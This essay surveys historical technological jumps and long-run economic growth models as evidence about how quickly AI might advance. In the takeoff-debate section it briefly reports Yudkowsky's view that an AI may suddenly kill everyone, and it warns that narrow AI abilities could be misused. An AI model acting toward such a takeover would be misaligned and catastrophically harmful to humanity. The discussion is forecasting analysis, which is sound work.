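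Nuclear weapons were so far ahead of the trend because they used a different source of energy. Chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons split the atoms' nuclei. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares how much energy various materials can release per kilogram. TNT releases 4.6 megajoules and hydrogen, the best chemical fuel in the comparison, releases 142. The weakest nuclear source, the radioactive gas tritium, releases more than 580,000. There is nothing in between, so chemists could not have reached nuclear energy levels by gradually improving their explosives.

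The first device to use a powerful principle may not be powerful itself. The first jet-propelled cars to beat cars with ordinary engines were only slightly faster, although later ones were much faster. Grace thinks nuclear weapons could not have started with such a small improvement because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. With less material, too few of the particles released by splitting atoms hit other atoms, and the reaction dies out.

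One reader objected that weak nuclear explosions are possible. A bomb made with impure plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing much energy, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon equivalent to about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 50 pounds, so it was about 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The objection therefore weakens the argument from critical mass more than it does the argument from energy. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

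Despite that gap, the first nuclear weapons cost more than TNT for the same explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Each additional early atomic bomb cost roughly $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole program is spread over the first nine bombs. The comparison favors TNT because it sets the price of the bare explosive against that of a finished weapon and leaves out delivery. A single bomber could carry an atomic bomb, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs would have required a huge fleet with its crews. Destruction per dollar may therefore have jumped even if energy per dollar did not.

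*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) considers two reasons why cost might improve more smoothly than other measures. First, people care about cost, so they search hard for small savings and usually find some. Second, a project that is a great bargain this year was probably a decent bargain last year, so somebody would already have started it. The second reason doesn't fit nuclear weapons well. Only a few years before 1945, most physicists did not think such weapons were possible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall.

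In other cases, the underlying technology improved steadily but could not affect the record until it crossed a threshold. Airplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years before they had the range to beat ships across the Atlantic. The first intercontinental missile followed the same pattern, and simple physics shows how large its jump had to be. A missile of this type burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so its speed determines how far it goes. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the most efficient angle needs a speed over the ground of:

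speed = √(acceleration due to gravity × distance ÷ 2)

For 1,600 miles, the shortest distance across the Atlantic, this comes to about 8,000 miles per hour. The fastest earlier crossing in the study's data, by a Lockheed Constellation airplane in 1945, averaged about 330. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that a missile would have been at least a hundred years ahead of the trend at any speed of about 2,660 miles per hour or more. A missile slower than that would have landed within 300 kilometers, so it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

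The transatlantic telegraph used a new medium, sending electrical signals through a wire instead of paper on a ship. Its jump in message speed also depended on geography, because the chains of signaling towers and early telegraphs that had already sped up messages on land didn't help send them across an ocean. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that measuring speed only across the Atlantic makes a jump more likely, because it excludes these intermediate technologies.

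The date of this jump may have depended on the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, who led five attempts to lay a cable between 1857 and 1866. The 1858 cable worked but failed within weeks, the public lost confidence, and Field couldn't raise enough money to try again until 1864. The next cable snapped in 1865 after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it, so Field founded another company and succeeded the following year. Grace thinks that without Field, fast communication across the Atlantic might have come years later, though the jump would have been about as large.

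The superconductor of 1987 was a new material. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists discovered the first one, mercury, in 1911, and it superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin, about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years, researchers slowly found materials that worked at somewhat higher temperatures, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986, two physicists tried a ceramic instead of the usual metals and alloys, and reached 35 kelvin.

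That record was 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, so the researchers did not count it as robust. But in 1987 a related ceramic superconducted at 93 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the gain of 58 kelvin was worth about 141 years of progress. It came in one year, which put the record about 140 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) also finds that the record then rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times as fast as before. A theory had been wrong about what temperatures were possible, and scientists found better materials quickly once they knew where to look.

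New ways of building can also cause a jump. The George Washington Bridge in New York had a deck only about 1/350 as thick as it was long, when 1/60 was usual for long suspension bridges. Its designer relied on a new theory that a longer deck needs less stiffness for its length, because its own weight helps hold it still.

Other jumps seem to have happened mostly because somebody decided to build something extreme. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the tallest structures had grown from 5 meters to 13 in about seven thousand years. The pyramid was 62.5 meters tall, and within about a century its successors reached 146.5. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, because few rulers wanted to pay for so much stone, though builders still knew how to pile it up.

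The Paris Gun may be a similar case. It was inaccurate, fired a small shell and wore out its barrels quickly. The German army accepted these flaws because it wanted to frighten Parisians and cared little about normal military usefulness. Grace suggests a gun like this may have been possible for some time before anyone had a reason to build one. If so, the jump reflects demand more than progress in artillery.

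### Famous inventions without a clear jump

AI Impacts found no point at which American syphilis deaths dropped ten years ahead of the trend, although penicillin quickly became the standard treatment for the disease. The sharpest drop was only five years ahead, and it came in about 1940, before doctors had any penicillin. By June 1942, the United States had made only enough to treat ten patients. Reported cases later fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but never abruptly enough to count as a jump.

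Penicillin was an enormous improvement over earlier syphilis drugs because far more patients completed the treatment. The older treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it, while an early figure for penicillin was 85%. But the older drugs were poisonous and required about a year of injections, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone finished. The arsenic drugs had also been an enormous improvement when they arrived in 1910, since doctors were still treating syphilis with mercury, which could kill the patient.

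The study covered only syphilis, so it is weaker evidence about penicillin in general. Survival from infected wounds, for example, might show a jump. AI Impacts also had no good figures for the full burden of treatment, including side effects and lost time, where penicillin probably helped most.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 removed the seeds from cotton. AI Impacts' best guess is that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day, but the data are too poor to establish a robust jump. Gins had already been improving quickly, and people went on using other methods for at least sixty years after Whitney's machine appeared. American cotton production was growing very fast before the machine and continued on much the same path after it, although many Americans learn at school that the gin transformed the South.

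The study included two measures of progress in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program, which rose very smoothly. The other was the error rate in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs label photographs. The winning error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, and a neural network called AlexNet cut it to about 16% in 2012. AlexNet's win led much of the field to switch to the methods behind today's AI. At the earlier pace, the gain would have taken around four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years early.

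The AlexNet result is weak evidence, because two earlier contests are hardly enough to establish a trend. But it does show that the size of a jump can be a poor guide to its importance. AlexNet's lead in one contest mattered much less than the evidence it gave researchers that larger neural networks, trained on more data, were worth pursuing.

### Where jumps were most common

The researchers sorted their measures by how closely each matched the technology's purpose. A product feature is a desirable quality of a useful object other than its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure is closer to the main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean with a gin.

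The 16 product features accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps, an average of 4.6 each. The other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Six of these measured product performance and had two jumps in total, both smaller than a hundred years. Another three measured overall value, such as the price of books, and had none, though their data were so poor that the researchers could easily have missed some. These figures include jumps that weren't robust.

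One possible explanation is that people work steadily on what they care about most and pick up small improvements as they become available. AI Impacts finds weak support for this in the history of Atlantic crossings. From 1841 to 1909, the record holders in the data were passenger liners, which competed for an unofficial title called the Blue Riband, and only one record was at least ten years ahead of the trend. After airplanes had taken over and airlines paid less attention to this record, there were four jumps of about twenty years each, in 1938, 1945, 1973 and 1974. The difference could equally be because aviation was a less settled technology than steamships.

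Another explanation is that overall performance depends on many parts, so a sudden improvement in one of them has less effect on the whole. Faster engines, for example, do little for a ship that spends half its time in port. But if this were right, basic physical quantities should be especially prone to sudden jumps, since they depend on few parts, and Grace did not find that they were.

If the pattern holds for AI, sudden jumps should be more common in narrow abilities than in overall usefulness. A model might improve suddenly at one kind of puzzle while becoming only slightly more useful to the average office. Narrow jumps could still be harmful, because some narrow abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, are dangerous by themselves.

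Jumps also tended to occur when the rate of progress changed. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. In 1956, for example, the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and afterwards it rose by 129 miles per hour a year. Grace concludes that people should expect more fast progress after a jump, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

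Some of the association between jumps and accelerations probably comes from the method. When progress speeds up, the researchers wait for the third point of the faster period before they start a new trend, so they compare the first fast records with the old, slow rate. A lasting acceleration can then easily look like a jump followed by an acceleration. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence about technology, but this doesn't make Grace's practical advice wrong. Someone who has just seen a record far above the old trend cannot yet know whether it is a single leap or the start of a faster period, and should take both possibilities seriously.

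Land speed records show that progress can speed up greatly without a clear jump. After jet-propelled cars arrived, the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. No car was ten years ahead of the average rate of progress since the first record, but four records were between 12 and 25 years ahead of shorter, more recent trends.

### Rare events that account for much of the progress

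AI Impacts reports that, on average, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance per year of making a large, robust jump, yet such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Such rare jumps could account for that much because each one brought more than a century's worth of progress at once.

Suppose a record rises by one unit a year for a thousand years, and a single invention during that time adds another 163 units. The rate of jumps is only 0.1% a year, but the one jump accounts for 14% of the total rise of 1,163 units. Most real trends had no large, robust jump. In those that did, such jumps supplied 38% of the progress on average.

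The annual figure is the probability of a jump next year, if next year resembles an average past year. Progress was very slow in many of those years, since some of the trends go back centuries or even millennia. A fast-moving field can progress more in a decade than building heights did in a thousand years, so it may have many more opportunities to jump each year.

The 14% figure is more useful for such a field because it does not depend on the calendar. It is the estimated chance that a given level of progress arrives as part of a large jump, whether reaching that level takes five years or five hundred. For somebody who expects AI to reach a certain ability within ten years, the annual rate suggests only about a 1% chance of a large jump along the way, while the 14% figure suggests roughly a one-in-seven chance that a large jump will carry AI past that level.

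The 14% figure is too high an estimate for AI, for two reasons. First, it comes from trends that the researchers chose because they expected jumps. Second, a jump is measured in years of progress at the previous rate, so a trend that is already very fast is very unlikely to produce a jump of a hundred years. In a discussion of these figures in about 2020, one participant imagined a secret project that spent ten thousand times as much on AI as the leading projects of the day. The computing power used in the largest projects had recently been doubling every three or four months, so even this project would have been less than four years ahead of the trend. Any government would have noticed a lead of that size, but AI Impacts would not have counted it as even a moderate jump.

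### A wider sample of technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had already searched for jumps independently, tried to avoid choosing likely cases by taking 50 technologies from a list of histories on Wikipedia, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they compiled it. The list includes nuclear power and rockets, but also candles, condoms, hearing aids and roller coasters. Sempere read about each technology, usually on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a jump in their history, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't.

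Sempere rated the jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) as big. These were aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminum, radar, radio, cars, transistors and a method of copying DNA. Because these were quick judgments, Sempere guessed that only a third would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounded to about 10%. AI Impacts had found a large, robust jump in three of the eight technologies that both studies covered, which gives the guess some support, but eight is a very small sample to base a correction on.

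To get an annual rate, Sempere looked at how long the big jumps had taken to arrive. The average was 88 years, excluding printing and counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that makes a big jump at some point has roughly a 1% chance of making it in any given year. If only one technology in ten makes such a jump, the overall chance is about 0.1% a year. AI Impacts arrived at the same figure, but the agreement is partly luck, because it had more jumps spread over much longer periods.

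Sempere then raised the estimate for AI from the historical sample's 10% to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, with a 2% chance each year if AI is a technology that makes one. Sempere acknowledged that the increase was a personal judgment, based partly on the impression that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might itself have been a jump. Others replied that GPT-3 was just a larger version of earlier models and performed about as well as researchers would have expected from its size.

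Critics also questioned several of the 12 big jumps. Petroleum use rose steeply after about 1850, but so does the use of any successful new product, and the rise doesn't mean that people suddenly became much better at heating or lighting their homes. Radar improved quickly during the Second World War because governments spent heavily on it. The transistor design that later made modern chips possible was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept improving at about the same rate when the design appeared. If these objections are right, 24% is too high even by Sempere's looser standard for a big jump.

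The choice of curve adds further uncertainty. Yuri Gagarin traveled around the world in 108 minutes in 1961. In Sempere's earlier study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, this is only 1 year ahead of a trend in which travel time falls by the same amount each year, but 27.5 years ahead of one in which it falls by the same percentage. The straight-line trend makes the first human spaceflight look almost routine, but it would soon have predicted negative travel times.

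A more basic objection is that both studies estimate the chance of a jump at any point in a technology's history, while people who worry about AI often have a particular moment in mind, such as when it reaches human ability across the board. A technology could easily have a 24% chance of a jump at some time and only a 5% chance of one at the moment that matters. One of Sempere's critics thought the chance for AI was lower still, because the many people already working on it had probably found most of the easy improvements. Grace's figure of 14% avoids part of this problem because it applies to any given level of progress, but applying it to AI means assuming that the important level is as likely as any other to fall within a jump.

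The rates in both studies may apply only while humans do the research, a caveat that Sempere raised. In these histories, years often passed between attempts, as they did for Cyrus Field. If AI systems did most of the work, they might try as many ideas in a year as people once tried in decades, and a chance of 0.1% or 1% a year would then be far too low. The effect on the share of progress that comes from jumps is harder to guess. Faster research might uncover surprising new methods more often, but it might also find the small improvements that human inventors skipped, which would make progress smoother.

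## Human origins, farming and industry as evidence that growth can speed up

A study of individual technologies can miss a change that comes from many technologies at once, so people who expect AI to break with the past often compare it with whole periods of history. In their account, early humans learned to build on each other's knowledge, later people took up farming, and some farming societies then industrialized. Humanity's growth sped up greatly after farming and again after industry. If AI caused another change in the growth rate, its effects could be enormous even if no single ability arrived earlier than past trends suggested.

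### Revolutions and single inventions

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) divide transformative change into three levels. At every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning no group could undo it, however determined or well funded. The levels differ in how many areas of life the change reaches and how extreme it is.

A narrowly transformative technology permanently changes one area. Nuclear weapons did this to war and diplomacy but had little effect on most people's work. A transformative technology, which corresponds to a general-purpose technology such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, changes most important areas of life and usually raises productivity across the economy. A radically transformative change also alters the long-run path of basic measures of human progress, such as income and health.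 In this scheme, only the farming and industrial revolutions reach this level.

Neither the agricultural nor the industrial revolution came from a single invention. Steam power was important to the industrial revolution, but historians disagree about whether it was decisive, and its gains took decades to reach the wider economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI might be unusual in this respect, because it is a method that can produce a cluster of technologies, including ones for language, vision and robotics.

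They leave open whether smaller changes must come before a radical one. The steam engine became a general-purpose technology before industry had transformed human life, so people had some warning. They think a technology could also have radical effects without lesser ones first, and preparing for that would take very different work.

### Growth as a series of faster periods

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled this history mathematically, using 54 estimates of world output (the value of everything people produce) over the past two million years. For most of that time, the estimates come from population figures, on the assumption that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth, each with its own fixed doubling time, fit these figures well.

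| Period | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

Output grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new period brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calculated that, at the slower of those speeds, output could grow by a larger factor within six years of the first noticeable change than it had in the previous two million years.

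Hanson called these suggestions fantastic, but noted that accurate predictions of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic. His simplest explanation for why growth was not faster all along is that some ways of growing may only be possible once the economy is large, dense or advanced enough.

The estimate of one or two weeks is much less precise than it looks. It comes from two transitions in human history, plus a third comparison with the growth of animal brains over hundreds of millions of years. It also depends on how the periods are combined. Hanson tried another version of the model that adds four exponential terms together, and it fit the data almost as well. In that version, the next doubling time could be from 18 days to four years. Doubling every four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be extremely fast but would still leave time for elections and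 court cases. The predicted dates for the next transition are even less certain, ranging from 1963 to 2162. In the abstract of the final paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period within the next century.

### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

A rival model has no separate periods. Growth simply speeds up as humanity gets larger. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived this from two assumptions. The first is that more people means more inventors. Everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. The second is that, for most of history, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones, because families grew until food ran short again. Population therefore grew in step with technology. Together, these assumptions give:

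growth rate of population = constant × population

In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays the same. Here it doubles whenever the population doubles. The solution to the equation is:

population after t years = starting population ÷ (1 − starting growth rate × t)

Suppose a population of 100 million starts out growing by 0.1% a year. After 1,000 years, the starting growth rate multiplied by the time equals 1, so the formula divides by zero.

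| Years passed | Growth stays at 0.1% | Growth rises with population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 500 | 165 million | 200 million |
| 900 | 246 million | 1 billion |
| 990 | 269 million | 10 billion |
| 999 | 272 million | 100 billion |
| 1,000 | 272 million | infinite |

This is the same kind of hyperbolic curve that fitted the size of the Royal Navy's ships, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The curve reaches infinity at a definite date if the growth rate rises as any positive power of the population, even a small one.

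In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fit a curve like this to world population over the previous two thousand years. They announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The world had a little over 8 billion people on that day.

Kremer also tested the idea by comparing regions that lost contact when the last ice age ended and rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with larger populations should have advanced faster, and they did. This result doesn't depend on the exact shape of a curve, but it comes from only a handful of places.

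In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman applied the hyperbolic model to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. To explain why growth accelerates, Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double the labor, capital and skills, which doubles output. They also double the technology, which doubles output again, to 4 units. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises to 36. By the same arithmetic, the generation after that produces 1,764 units. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation.

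In Roodman's best fit, output reaches infinity in about 2047, give or take 16 years. The equations treat innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to develop and adopt, and with those delays output would become very large but remain finite. The infinite result also suggests that the model leaves out something that would matter by then. When Roodman added natural resources to one simulation, growth exploded, used up the resources and then collapsed.

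The result is much more useful as a warning against assuming steady growth than for predicting when growth might explode. An economy that invests in its own technology doesn't naturally settle at 2% or 3% growth a year, so steady growth needs an explanation as much as explosive growth would.

The hyperbolic model and Hanson's model both allow for much faster growth, but only Hanson's includes real breaks in the past. On the hyperbolic curve, the farming and industrial revolutions are small variations in one long acceleration, and a speed-up caused by AI could be its next stage. Roodman tested this by fitting the hyperbolic model to data up to 1700 and simulating later growth. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and similar tests for 1870 and 1913 also gave surprisingly high results. So the nineteenth century looks like a real change in the growth rate, even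 compared with a model that already includes acceleration.

### Poor data and the slowdown since 1960

Both models depend on figures for ancient times that may be little better than guesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had apparently not used before, and the best-supported series were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. He concluded that a single speed-up around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well, which gives less reason to expect another.

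One long stretch of Kremer's table doesn't fit the theory. Population grew by about 0.12% a year from 1000 BC to AD 1, but by only about 0.04% a year over the next thousand years, although there were many more people to have ideas. This kind of data also can't settle the matter. In the numerical example above, the two populations differ by only about a fifth after 500 years, and estimates of ancient populations could easily be wrong by more than that.

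In a reply, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too uncertain to show acceleration. He still preferred the hyperbolic model because it has fewer adjustable parts and because growth clearly kept speeding up after 1500. The data for that later period are much better, and three fixed growth rates fit them badly. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, also leaves both interpretations open. Everyone in this debate accepts that growth sped up over the last few centuries. If that happened only once, it shows only that growth can speed up, but a pattern going back ten thousand years would be a reason to expect it to happen again.

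The period since about 1960 is a problem for both models. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), Scott Alexander explains that population stopped growing hyperbolically because people began to have fewer children as they got richer. New ideas still made people richer, but the added wealth no longer led to more people who could come up with ideas.

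Output growth has slowed less than population growth, but it has still fallen short of predictions. Hanson's preferred version implies that world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year around 2020, and that growth should have been speeding up. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Roodman's model also predicts faster growth since 1990 than occurred.

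Kremer's fuller model is consistent with the slowdown, since it allows population growth to fall once people are rich enough. The theory that more inventors bring faster progress could therefore be right even though growth has stopped accelerating. But the feedback loop has already stopped once, for reasons unrelated to technology, which makes it a less reliable basis for predicting the future.

Some economists doubt that productivity even grows exponentially. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so the percentage gain slowly shrinks. A gain of 2 points a year is 2% growth when productivity is at 100 but 1% when it is at 200. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. But Philippon also finds that the size of the yearly gain changed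 at certain points in the more distant past, so this model leaves room for speed-ups too.

### How long the transitions took

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, points out that these transitions were slow. Farming populations had been growing for several thousand years before farming overtook hunting in Hanson's model. Historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution from about 1750 to 1850. Someone living during either transition might have noticed new crops or mills, but would not have seen the world change completely in a few years.

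The usual reply is that the first transition took millennia and the second took a century or two, so a third might take only decades or years. This is a reasonable guess, but two cases can't establish a trend.

Hanson's model also suggests that the suddenness of a transition depends on whether the new economy competes with the old one or helps it. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land, so farming replaced hunting quite sharply. The industrial transition was smoother because better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools. The transition to AI could be abrupt, like the one to farming, if AI mostly replaces human work, but a smoother transition is more likely if AI still needs people for important parts of the job.

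### The dispute over human evolution

The oldest proposed example of growth speeding up is the appearance of humans. Chimpanzees are our close relatives and have similar brains, but they have never built anything like a city. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about what this implies for AI.

Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Evolution can add only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change in design must have greatly increased general ability. Natural selection favored brains that were good at making handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same kind of brain could later design nuclear power plants. If AI developers find a similar change, AI could go from moderately useful to overwhelmingly powerful with little in between.

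Christiano answers that evolution selected for leaving more offspring, not for the ability to build technology, and that a trait can change very suddenly when nothing has been selecting for it. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. If some ability makes AI much more useful, they will probably build a weak version of it early and then improve it. The AI Impacts study gives this argument a little support, because it found far more jumps in secondary features of products than in measures close to their main purpose.

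Yudkowsky objects that Christiano has only shown why AI might be different, without giving a reason to expect smooth progress. He argues that humans exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, so a small change in design must be able to bring a great gain in ability. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each round of splitting atoms produces 0.999 times as many free neutrons as the last, but grows without limit at 1.001 times, although the reactor has barely changed.

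Asking why other animals have so little culture could help answer this question. The AI Alignment Forum post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* suggests that evolution may have overlooked a useful ability, or that the ability may not be very useful until an animal is already close to human in other respects. If evolution overlooked it, selectively breeding chimpanzees for learning from each other should help them even without larger brains, which would favor Christiano's view. If small amounts of culture are nearly worthless, usefulness comes in jumps, which would favor Yudkowsky's. Nobody has run this breeding experiment, and it would take too long to inform decisions about AI.

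Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap came from a special circumstance. Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on their knowledge, each generation could start where the last had stopped. Developers already train AI on the accumulated writings of humanity, so Pope sees no similar untapped source of rapid gains for AI.

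How fast the human leap looks also depends on the timescale. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes their technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of that time. Even if fully modern brains are only 40,000 years old, as some researchers believe, farming and cities came about 30,000 years later. Yudkowsky regards 10,000 years as very short in evolutionary time, and thinks the equivalent for AI might be a month or an hour. But most of what humans gained in those 10,000 years came from people learning from each other over hundreds of generations, so evolutionary time may be the wrong scale. The example is good evidence that a modest change in a brain can eventually have vast effects, but weak evidence about how quickly they would follow in AI.

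The dispute affects which warning signs to look for. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year, so economic statistics would show something extraordinary happening. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, because laws and bureaucracy will keep weaker AI from transforming the economy first. If he is right, normal growth figures don't mean people are safe. Christiano's scenario isn't reassuring either, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that it is much faster than any mainstream view.

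### Could AI make the economy grow faster?

Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report by Tom Davidson, defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year. At that rate output doubles in under three years. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by only about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson takes an explosion seriously mainly because AI could restore the feedback loop that ended around 1960. If AI systems can replace workers and researchers, an economy with more output can build more of them, and they will produce further output and ideas. Societies may choose to have fewer children as they get richer, but they have no similar reason to build fewer AI systems.

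Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ widely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which economic growth reaches 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, a possibility Leopold Aschenbrenner has raised.

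Much of this disagreement is about bottlenecks. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production is like a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives two of Jones's examples. The space shuttle *Challenger* was immensely sophisticated, but the failure of one part destroyed it. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users, who still have to decide what to calculate, are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

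Bottlenecks delay the gains from AI because most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. If AI makes half the work of producing something instantaneous, people can make twice as much in the same time. If it takes over 90% of the work, they can make ten times as much, and at 99%, a hundred times as much. Over fifty years, reaching 50% would add only about 1.4% a year to growth, while reaching 90% would add 4.7% and reaching 99% nearly 10%.

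Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used American data to estimate how this has worked so far. Within individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so an economy gains by handing tasks to machines. In a discussion summarized in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attributed about half of past economic growth to automation. Their projections are surprisingly modest. Output would be 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, according to figures quoted by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

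That projection depends heavily on how quickly automation proceeds. In a faster scenario where every automated task improves as rapidly as computer chips have, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. So even economists who emphasize bottlenecks can project growth far above any historical rate. In the journal version of his essay, Jones calls an acceleration "distinctly possible", although American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years.

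Researchers have proposed several bottlenecks that might last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if even one essential physical task remains impossible to automate, the economy will still need people, however much computing power it has. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the last bottleneck will be checking AI's work. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that required human oversight would limit growth. By the arithmetic above, however, that limit might apply only after output had risen a hundredfold, far more than the world has gained from any single technology.

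*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can still tend towards infinity despite bottlenecks, provided that tasks are automated quickly enough.

Similar limits may apply to AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares making AI more efficient with population growth in the older models, because the same computers can then run more automated researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of total research effort at least doubles the supply of this research labor. Otherwise, growth slows down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other inputs that could run short, including human labor, data and the computing power needed for experiments.

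Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues more generally that some forecasts of an explosion are highly sensitive to the assumed returns to investment. If returns are slightly below a critical value, growth eventually levels off, and if they are slightly above it, output heads for infinity. Roodman found that explosions were the normal result under a broad range of assumptions when technology could grow too, so the outcome may be less sensitive than this suggests. But the historical data come from economies where people did most of the work, so economists have not been able to measure these returns in an economy where AI does.

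Jones adds that bottlenecks may limit AI's benefits more than its harms, because making an economy much more productive requires strengthening nearly all of its weak links, while breaking just one may cause serious damage. An AI that was superhuman at software but mediocre at everything else might do little for growth, yet a malicious user could use it to attack the financial system.

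## When a comparison with the past supports a prediction

People who reason from history make very different forecasts about AI. If AI is like electricity or the internet, its effects will take decades to spread. AI Impacts' record of measured trends suggests that large jumps in ability are uncommon but account for a fair share of progress. If AI is like farming or industry, the world economy might start doubling every few weeks, or at least every few years.

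These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different quantities. The history of electricity shows how quickly people adopt a technology, AI Impacts studied how suddenly performance improves, and Hanson modeled the growth of total output. AI could improve smoothly, spread slowly for fifteen years and then speed up growth enormously, in which case all of these comparisons would have been useful. But they still imply different eventual effects on growth. Electricity raised growth by a few percentage points a year at most, while a transition of the size Hanson describes would raise it more than a hundredfold. Counting AI's similarities to each precedent won't settle which one is the better guide.

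### Why similarity is not enough

An argument by analogy starts with a familiar case, the source, that shares some known features with a less familiar one, the target. It concludes that a further feature of the source probably belongs to the target too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives an example in which this reasoning fails. Being the same color is logically the same kind of relation between swans as being the same length is between line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

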